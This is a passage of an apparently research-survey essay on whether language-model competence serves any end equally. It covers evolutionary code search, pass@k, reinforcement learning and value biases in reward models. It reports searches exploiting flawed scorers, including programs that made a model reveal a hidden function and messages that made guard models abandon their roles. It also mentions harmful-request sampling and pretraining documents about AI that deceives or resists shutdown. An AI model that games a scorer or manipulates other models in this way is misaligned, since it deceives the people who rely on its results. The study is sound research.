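Because the scorer sets the goal, a flawed scorer can set the wrong one. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search found loopholes instead of solutions. Some evaluators checked a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, only at sample points, and the search produced proposals that met the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere.

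Other loopholes involved language models. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to question a cheap model about a hidden mathematical function. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but certain questions made it do so, and the best programs competed on how fast they could extract the answer. In a logic puzzle, cheap models played three guards who knew which door hid the largest prize. A logically perfect program appeared within minutes but won an average of only $83 out of a possible $110, because the guards often misunderstood its convoluted questions. Later proposals reworded the questions, then switched to messages designed to make the guards abandon their roles, one of which won the full $110.

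The evaluator counted money and the generator could write manipulative messages, so selection produced manipulation that nobody had asked for. This supports the claim that a scorer can direct a generator's competence to an end its user never stated. It is also an example of the over-optimisation described earlier, with a program as the scorer.

Later systems have the same problem. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks. They rescored the winning programs from a sample of the programming-contest runs on private tests that the search had never used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems in the sample. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

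### What the loop adds to selection

Best-of-N draws every answer from one distribution, p(y | x). AlphaEvolve draws from p(y | x, D), where D is the set of earlier programs and scores in the prompt, and D changes from round to round. The scores therefore affect what the model generates next as well as ranking what it has already generated, and the N-fold limit on best-of-N applies only within a round.

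As in guided decoding, selections made in stages compound. The improved matrix-multiplication program took 15 successive edits. If each had a 1% chance of appearing, given the ones before it, finding them one after another would take about 1,500 proposals, while a single draw would contain all 15 only once in 10^30 attempts. The saving depends on an evaluator that rewards partial progress, since otherwise the early edits would not be kept. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles without a smooth score. When they looked for cylinders that all touch one another, scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the contacts.

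Novikov and colleagues tested the loop by removing parts of it. Results on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem got worse when the model was given the same starting program every time, and also when the prompt lacked background on the problem.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the loop matters much in general. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the AlphaEvolve type, with plain best-of-N on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. Best-of-N did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A simple variant, which added randomly chosen earlier programs to the prompt provided they ran, did at least as well on six. The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. Still, if independent samples come close to the best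 known results, much of the competence was already in the generator's distribution, as the argument for neutrality requires.

The same experiments show how much people contribute when they set up a problem. ShinkaEvolve reached a known record for packing circles in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, and in one of three when the prompt was minimal. On another problem, where lower is better, search had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem and its evaluator, every method reached 0.3482. A scorer that captures the goal can take much longer to write than to install. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

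Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a search were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted earlier. This is another sign of the generator's influence, since it often repeats what it wrote before even though feedback has changed the prompt.

The generator does not always stay fixed either. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system whose models anyone can download, keeps it fixed and reports results that match or beat AlphaEvolve's on five of nine benchmarks. But *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) trains the generator by reinforcement learning during the search, and this consistently beat a FunSearch-style search with a frozen generator. As with rejection sampling, part of the objective ends up in the weights, so this is a weaker example of competence that has no objective until a scorer supplies one.

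### Reweighting helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Engineers can also combine several learned scorers while a model is writing. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) built such a system for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, generates seven versions of the next step of an answer. Three scorers rate them, and a user sets how much each scorer counts.

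Each scorer is a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, plus a small set of extra weights trained for one objective. If p_k is that model's probability with the extra weights for objective k, and p_0 its probability without them, a step y of L tokens gets the score

S_k(y) = (b/L)·(log p_k(y) − log p_0(y))

where b is a constant. A step scores well if training for the objective made it more likely. The system puts the three scores on a common scale, compares the candidates in pairs and draws the next step at random, with better candidates more likely.

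The researchers tried seven weightings on 120 prompts, and another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the weightings, with the 7-billion-parameter model on its own for comparison.

| Weight on helpfulness / honesty / harmlessness | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.799 | 0.955 | 0.651 |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.649 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.799 | 0.973 | 0.680 |
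| ½ / 0 / ½ | 0.787 | 0.968 | 0.694 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0.801 | 0.960 | 0.685 |
| 7-billion-parameter model alone | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 |

The system's balanced score (the harmonic mean of the three grades) averaged 0.797 over all seven weightings, against 0.750 for the larger model alone. Quality and honesty rose, while safety fell by 0.011. Some of the gain may come from using the smaller model to generate the answers, because the comparison doesn't include that model without scorers.

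The weights had little effect, which is the more telling result for the question of neutrality. Putting all the weight on honesty gave the lowest honesty grade in the table, and a setting that ignored the honesty scorer gave the highest. The balanced score varied by 0.028 across the seven weightings, about as much as it varied for the larger model alone (0.030), which has no weights to change. The correlation between a weight and the matching grade was +0.21, which was not statistically significant.

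The generator may still have been steerable, because the experiment selected only weakly among candidates. With its settings, the system would pick a candidate 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measures used in the final draw only about three times as often as one 1.5 below on both. The generator's own probabilities also counted for half of each paired comparison. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), whose method selects among continuations at sentence and paragraph breaks, reports "controlled and predictable shifts" between objectives.

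Two rival methods in the Swiss-Knife experiment changed the output much more, but mostly towards refusing. One, which mixes the probabilities of several models, scored 0.991 for safety but refused two-thirds of the prompts. The other, which averages the models' weights, scored 0.998 for safety when set to harmlessness alone, but its quality score fell to 0.408.

Changing a scorer in Swiss-Knife takes 0.05 milliseconds. Scoring, however, slows the system to about 2 tokens a second, compared with 24.5 for the larger model alone.

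### Did any of these goals go against the generator?

The range of goals has kept growing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists uses in DNA sequencing, electricity grids, chip design, delivery routes and advertising. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

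But none of these scorers clearly rewards a goal that the generator disfavours, like goal B in the earlier two-goal example. Developers train language models to write working code, solve mathematical problems, and be helpful, honest and harmless, so these scorers mostly reward what the generator already does readily, as with goal A. The closest case to goal B is the manipulation of the guards, but that happened in a toy puzzle, and nobody measured how rare such proposals were.

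The results therefore show that a wide range of goals can be reached, but not that they all take the same number of samples or yield equally good solutions. Some problems took far more work than others, but they also differed in difficulty. A pair of tasks matched for difficulty might ask for a scheduler that shares capacity fairly and then for one that secretly favours a single customer.

Program search could also hide a generator's leanings, because the prompt need not reveal what a program is for. A rule for planning delivery routes, for example, is equally useful to a hospital and a smuggler. When the prompt doesn't reveal the purpose, the generator's leanings about it can't affect the work. This helps anyone who wants to use the competence for a new end, but success in such cases doesn't show that the generator would work equally well if the prompt revealed that end.

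### When the judge is also a language model

A language model's judgment of an answer often conflicts with the probability it assigns to writing that answer. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to each of a set of answers, then asked the same model whether each answer was correct. One prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a high probability to a short email with too few placeholders, but rejected it when asked to check it.

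Across answers to the same prompt, the correlation between a model's probability for an answer and its judgement of that answer was only 0.16 for instruction-following, 0.32 for naming members of a category and 0.34 for Python code, a task done by a larger model. On this evidence, the probability is a poor guide to the judgement. Using a model to judge its own samples can therefore change what a system returns, even though the same weights generate and judge the answers.

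Some of the disagreement arises because a model is more likely to produce some answers than others, regardless of whether they are correct. When asked for a noble gas, a model outputs "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though it may rate both as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability the model assigns to an answer without the question. The correlation rose to 0.44 for instruction-following and 0.50 for categories, but fell to 0.22 for code. A different correction, based on asking the model for a wrong answer, raised the correlation for code to 0.39.

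A low sampling probability doesn't by itself show that a model is biased against an answer, because the answer may just be an uncommon thing to write. Finding the answer takes as many samples whichever explanation is right.

The disagreement supports treating proposer and judge as separate roles, but the two aren't independent. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to give higher probability to the answers they judged correct, the correlation for instruction-following rose to 0.63. A language model used as a judge also has values from its own training, so it adds more to the system than the goal written in its instructions.

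## Does success under repeated sampling reveal competence that serves no particular end?

The case for neutral competence depends on what a generator can produce in many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@k is often far higher than the accuracy of a single answer, which suggests that a language model has a lot of competence that any scorer could draw on. It is harder to tell from pass@k scores whether that competence serves all ends equally well.

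### How researchers estimate pass@k

For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers draw N samples, with N at least as large as k, count the correct ones, C, and compute

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of possible k-sample groups that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 include neither correct one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

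This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the true value. Replacing p with C/N in the simpler formula gives 67% here, and such estimates are too low on average. Drawing only k samples and checking whether any is correct would also give an unbiased estimate, but a much noisier one. Testers then average the estimates over all the problems in a benchmark.

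### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) applied this measure on an unusually large scale. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They also made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects.

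| Generator | Task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

With repeated attempts, a weaker and cheaper model fixed more of the SWE-bench Lite bugs than the best system of the time, which fixed 43% with a single attempt. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models scored zero in the last row because they had seen less code in training.

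For most models and tasks, log(pass@k) is close to a·k^b, with a and b both negative, so the shortfall from 1 shrinks roughly as a power of k. On a single problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, the failure rate after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the difference to the hardest problems. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below any small value x is proportional to x^s, the unsolved share falls as a power law, roughly 1/k^s.

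The same paper finds a similar distribution of success rates in attempts to make frontier systems answer 159 harmful requests. Repeated sampling therefore produces some answers that developers train models to avoid. But the harmful requests differ from the mathematics problems in almost every respect, so comparing the two distributions can't show whether harmful answers take more samples than harmless ones of equal difficulty.

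### Finding a correct answer and recognising it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, but using the correct answer requires picking it out from the others. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on MATH, pass@k rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote, by the ArmoRM reward model, and by a vote weighted with the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting chooses the most common answer, so it misses correct answers that are rare, and the reward model was little better at finding them.

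For software fixes, the gap has since become much smaller. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt per task solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight was correct for 79.0%. Other language-model calls, without access to the hidden tests, rejected patches that looked wrong and compared the rest in pairs. The patches they chose solved 76.4% of the tasks, which is 78% of the improvement over a single attempt that a perfect scorer would have achieved.

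A scorer can distinguish useful candidates from useless ones even if its individual judgements are poor. If it prefers a useful candidate to a useless one with probability ½ + σ, a majority of r independent votes gets that pair wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.1, 300 votes bring the probability of error below 0.3%, but if σ = 0, adding votes doesn't help. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a generator can produce useful answers almost every time and still leave a scorer unable to identify them.

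For a fixed set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B, giving the scorer access to the surrounding code raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the possible improvement it captured from 24% to 40%. So directing a generator toward a new end requires a scorer with information about that end, as well as a preference for it.

Better judging also can't help when none of the sampled patches is correct. This was true of 89% of the tasks that the GPT-5.4 nano system still failed with eight patches, and doubling the number of patches raised the share of tasks with at least one correct patch only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Some of these tasks may be blind spots, on which the generator practically never succeeds, though 16 samples are too few to distinguish a probability of zero from one of 1%.

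### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Lambert's elicitation view suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only draws out what the base model could already do. If so, the competence was present before anyone rewarded it, which would support the argument that competence can exist without an objective.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and questions about images, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. With one sample, the trained models were well ahead. With tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. One series of measurements, on the Omni-MATH problem set with Qwen2.5-7B, shows the change during training:

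| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. Yue and colleagues give the same breakdown for a set of coding problems, where the trained model solved only one that the starting model had not. For two AIME problems, they also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable for the base model as its own most typical solutions. They conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains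 a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise pass@k throughout.

"Limit" may be too strong a word for some of these results. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six produced models that scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the MATH500 benchmark, and three did so on the new Omni-MATH problems. The clear losses relative to the base model came with longer training.

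Other work supports a milder version of the claim. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When sampled up to 64 times per problem, the untrained model solved all of them. Short training mostly taught the model to format its work usefully, while sustained training also modestly improved its reasoning.

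The training method helps explain the pattern. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none scores above the average, so the rewards don't favor any of them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action only after enough groups in which that action won. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses at large k will occur mainly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time.

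The same obstacle applies to rewards for any other end. Goal B in the earlier example had a probability of 0.0001 per sample, so a group of eight answers would contain a success about once in 1,250 groups. A developer who replaced the reward for A with a reward for B would have almost nothing to reinforce. Training on a new objective therefore also depends on how often the generator already achieves it, though a little outside help can change this. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guided the model on a few problems near the edge of its ability, so that some attempts succeeded and reinforcement could take over. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

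### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any problem with a nonzero chance of success. When answers are short, chance alone can bring it close. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve a given problem 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Guessing could also account for much of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, where many answers are short numbers.

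Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that base models seem to catch up because they can reach right answers through wrong reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as correct only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are right. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, using a smaller language model to check each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up by the ordinary measure, which checks only the final answer, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of samples (K) up to 1,024. The difference was slight on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which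 contains many physics questions.

They also argue that rewarding the final answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share c of the model's attempts use correct reasoning. The average reward is then cα + (1 − c)β. Attempts with correct reasoning earn (1 − c)(α − β) more than this on average, and faulty ones earn c(α − β) less, so training that favours above-average attempts favours correct reasoning. The argument fails when a faulty habit produces right answers more reliably than careful work does, because training then reinforces the habit.

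Human checks suggest that guessing explains only some of the success under repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged 96 of them valid. Three of the other nine reached answers that matched errors in the benchmark's answer key, which sound reasoning would not have produced. Yue and colleagues read the base model's work on the school problems it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25. They also saw base models overtake trained ones on code, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. Guessing probably accounts for some, but not all, of the base models' advantage in mathematics at high sample counts.

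### Problems gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same while the set of questions it solves changes. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question, with between 1,024 and 16,384 samples each in most comparisons. A question counts as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

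| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

For every model tested, more questions became unsolvable than became solvable, although most of the questions that were solvable before remained so. On a graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both it and its starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against 40%. On a few kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts tested.

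Every permitted answer has a nonzero probability, so "lost" can only mean too rare to observe. Even 8,192 failures show only that p is below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. Questions near this threshold may land in either column by chance, but if training had changed nothing, about equal numbers should land in each. Guessing complicates the comparison more. The trained models' final answers were less varied, so they would reach fewer correct answers by accident, and the starting model may have answered some of the lost questions only by guessing.

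Reinforcement learning does not have to narrow the range this much, and other training can widen it. With the same starting model and data, supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9% on Minerva at 256 samples, compared with 63.2% before training and 55.2% after reinforcement learning. With one sample, reinforcement learning scored higher than fine-tuning, 40.8% to 36.0%.

### What changes when a model learns to reason

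These comparisons treat each model as a whole. In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, intervened in the writing process to find out which of the trained model's choices produce its advantage. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. Each intervention then altered how the base model wrote its answers:

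| Intervention on the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, plus the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% |
| The trained model's favourite token wherever the two disagree | 18.44% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% |
| Insert "Wait" and "Re" by fixed rules | 2.29% |

The researchers first tried power sampling, which draws whole answers with probability proportional to p(y)^4 and so favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. It improved pass@1 by 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH-500 problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME. This suggests that on hard problems the base model's most probable answers aren't reliably its correct ones, and that extra information about correctness has to come from outside its probabilities.

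Very little of that information was needed, at least when counted in tokens. The researchers gave both models the same unfinished answer and compared their most likely next tokens. Where these differed, at about 4% of positions, the program used the trained model's token, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

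The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the first word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Later replacements added another 5.2 points. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had never solved in 16 attempts, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and pause words such as "Wait" made up a small share. Adding pause words by rule made results worse, because the rule inserts them whether or not the reasoning needs a pause. The base model's uncertainty predicts quite well where training changes its choice of token, but not which token replaces it.

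Counting tokens also understates the trained model's influence, because each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues from. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

With 256 samples, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, but the hybrid solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, while its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Choosing one of the two models for each whole answer, in proportions that matched the hybrid's pass@1, gave only 61.45%. A larger pair of models showed the same pattern. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so it used more computing for the same number of attempts. The researchers graded only final answers, which leaves room for guessing, and the hybrid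 gave slightly more varied answers than the trained model. They also say that their results don't show reinforcement learning creating reasoning that the base model could never produce.

For the argument about goals, the hybrid is much like guided decoding, with the trained model acting as a scorer that intervenes at a few points. An unmodified generator can evidently supply most of the words of a successful solution while another component makes a few decisive choices, which is good evidence that competence and direction can be separated to some degree. But the component that supplied the direction was the same base model after 460 steps of training on mathematics. The experiment also did not test steering the generator towards an end that it rarely serves.

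All of these comparisons between base and trained models use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much ability longer training adds to larger models.

### From latent competence to neutral competence

A high pass@k shows that a model can reach correct answers on the tasks tested, whoever is right about reinforcement learning. Those tasks are mathematics, proofs, code, puzzles and questions of fact. People have written down enormous numbers of correct answers to such problems, and they value the answers enough to build benchmarks and automatic checkers for them. A model that learned to predict text would become competent at these tasks whether or not it had any competence for less common ends. The Pythia models' failure in programming contests is a clear example of competence ending where relevant training text was probably scarce.

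A pass@k curve would not distinguish a generator that serves every end equally well from one that serves only the ends its text and training favoured, if the benchmark contains only favoured ends. Showing that latent competence is also neutral requires the matched pairs of tasks proposed earlier, with the same checker for both purposes.

One way to build such a pair is to change only the stated purpose. For the earlier rule for planning delivery routes, the vans could carry blood to hospitals in one prompt and smuggled cigarettes in the other. The map, the required program and the tests are identical, so the task is equally hard and any difference in success comes from the purpose.

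Sometimes the end has to be visible in the answer. A simulated negotiation could give both sides identical positions and have the generator write a bargaining program for one of them. That side would be a tenants' association in half of the runs and a firm that defrauds tenants in the other half. In both cases, the simulator would score the program by the share of the money it wins.

Testers could then estimate pass@k for each purpose over a wide range of k. If the hospital's chance of success per sample were small on every problem, and the smuggler's were a tenth of it, the smuggler's curve would have the same shape but need ten times as many samples to reach each level. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family differ in roughly this way, so the ratio of sample counts would be a natural summary, and it would directly measure whether the two purposes need the same number of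 samples.

The answers would have to be long enough to rule out lucky guesses. Testers should also count refusals separately, because a model that refuses nine times in ten but is otherwise just as skilled needs ten times as many samples. Testing both a base model and its post-trained version would help separate the effect of the text from the effect of later training. A graded score, such as the length of the route, would show whether the smuggler gets equally good work or only work that passes.

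## Does pretraining alone make some ends more likely than others?

A base model looks like a good candidate for neutrality. Nobody has yet rewarded it for being helpful or polite, and its training text includes sermons, manifestos, sales pitches and confessions by people who wanted very different things. But to call it neutral could mean that it has learned to write from many value systems, or that it gives those systems equal probability. Suppose every answer y to a prompt x reflects some value system v. Then

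p(y | x) = Σ_v p(v | x)·p(y | v, x)

where p(v | x) is the weight of that value system after the prompt, and p(y | v, x) is the chance that someone with those values would write y. A model may be very accurate about what such a person would write and still hardly ever write it, because the weight is small.

Nothing in pretraining pushes a model to give all ends equal probability. If 90% of the people who answer a certain question online hold view A and 10% hold view B, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives B a 10% probability. Base models can give heads and tails nearly equal probability, but few questions about how to live have answers that are so evenly split in the training text.

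The prompt changes how likely each end is. If it contains a phrase that holders of B are 20 times as likely to write as holders of A, the odds of B rise from 1:9 (10%) to 20:9 (69%). A base model's leanings therefore always depend on the prompt, which makes them hard to measure.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

Some of the clearest measurements come from a study of reward models, the scorers that developers usually build by training an existing language model further. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a finished reward model keeps biases from the language model it started from.

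Their method has a reward model score single words as answers to a question. In an earlier test, the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The new study covered ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. It used 54 prompts in varied wording, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. The researchers took their words from psychologists' lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

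On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based scorers did, and communion words lower. On prompts for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This is evidence against a mere bias towards familiar words, which would have put the same words high both times. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

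The Llama-based scorers favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words (3.67 and 2.33 on average), while the Gemma-based scorers' top ten had on average five communion words and no agency words. On a second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, the scorers also differed by base model for the best thing. Llama-based scorers ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based scorers ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, only care showed the expected reversal.

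Christian and colleagues then looked for the split in the language models themselves by computing the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns after the same prompts. The split appeared in both the chat and pretrained versions, and it again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. In at least these two small models, then, the difference existed before post-training.

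They also compared whole vocabularies. Any two models p and q define a reward that would tilt p into q, and it is proportional to log(q/p). That ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by how often the models use the token:

½·(p + q)·(log q − log p)

With the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B as p and Llama 3.2 3B as q, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. Because these were all chat models, the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

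### How much preference data removes the difference?

The published scorers differed in data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two scorers narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on a different dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data brought the scorers closer, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring them together.

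That figure doesn't hold for every base model. A scorer built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based scorer remained at the largest amount of training data. Two published scorers still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

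A closed gap would show that two scorers agree. That wouldn't prove neutrality either, because both might have learned the annotators' leanings.

The training method may matter as much as the amount of data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the base model Llama-3.1-8B political leanings and then tried to remove them. They fine-tuned eleven copies on survey questions, varying the proportion of answers that matched the majority of Democrats rather than the majority of Republicans. Among the copies' answers that matched one party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats' ranged from 0% to 99%.

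A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought every copy to even agreement. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach even agreement. On some training paths that included GRPO, no mix brought certain copies back to even agreement. Fine-tuning produced these leanings, so they are only a proxy for any that pretraining might produce.

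Training also exaggerated majorities in the data. When most of the answers were one party's, the models agreed with that party more often than the data did, although this mostly disappeared when they reasoned before answering. In a further test, smaller models trained on the answers of a model with a political leaning acquired some of its preferences along with its competence, at least as measured by stated opinions. This happened even when the training material contained no explicit questions of opinion.

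### When the scorer has the same leanings as the generator

Inherited leanings matter twice in a system of generator and scorer, because they can affect both the proposals and the choice among them. Suppose a scorer's rating of an answer is G, which reflects the intended goal, plus H, which it inherited from the language model inside it. For two answers a and b, the tilted log-odds become

log(q*(a)/q*(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (G(a) − G(b))/β + (H(a) − H(b))/β

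If developers build the generator and the scorer from the same language model, the generator's term and the inherited term will often favour the same option. For example, suppose the generator recommends staying near one's family three times as often as taking a distant job. The scorer has no instruction about this choice, so G is equal for both options, but it inherits a bias of one β towards family. That bias raises the odds of recommending family from 3:1 to about 8:1.

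Training a replacement scorer from the same language model would change G but might leave much of H in place, so both the generator and the scorer could keep some of the old preferences. A scorer built on a different model might offset the generator's preferences or add its own. AlphaEvolve's evaluators avoid this problem because a program that counts points on a grid inherits no preferences from a language model.

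### Changing what the training text says about AI

Comparing Gemma with Llama can't show which texts caused the difference, because the two companies' models differ in much besides their data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a controlled experiment on one topic, the behaviour of AI systems. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens:

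- The unfiltered version had ordinary web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- For the filtered version, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and other text took its place.
- The other two versions had the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the total. In one version the documents described AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. In the other they described systems that face the same temptations and behave well.

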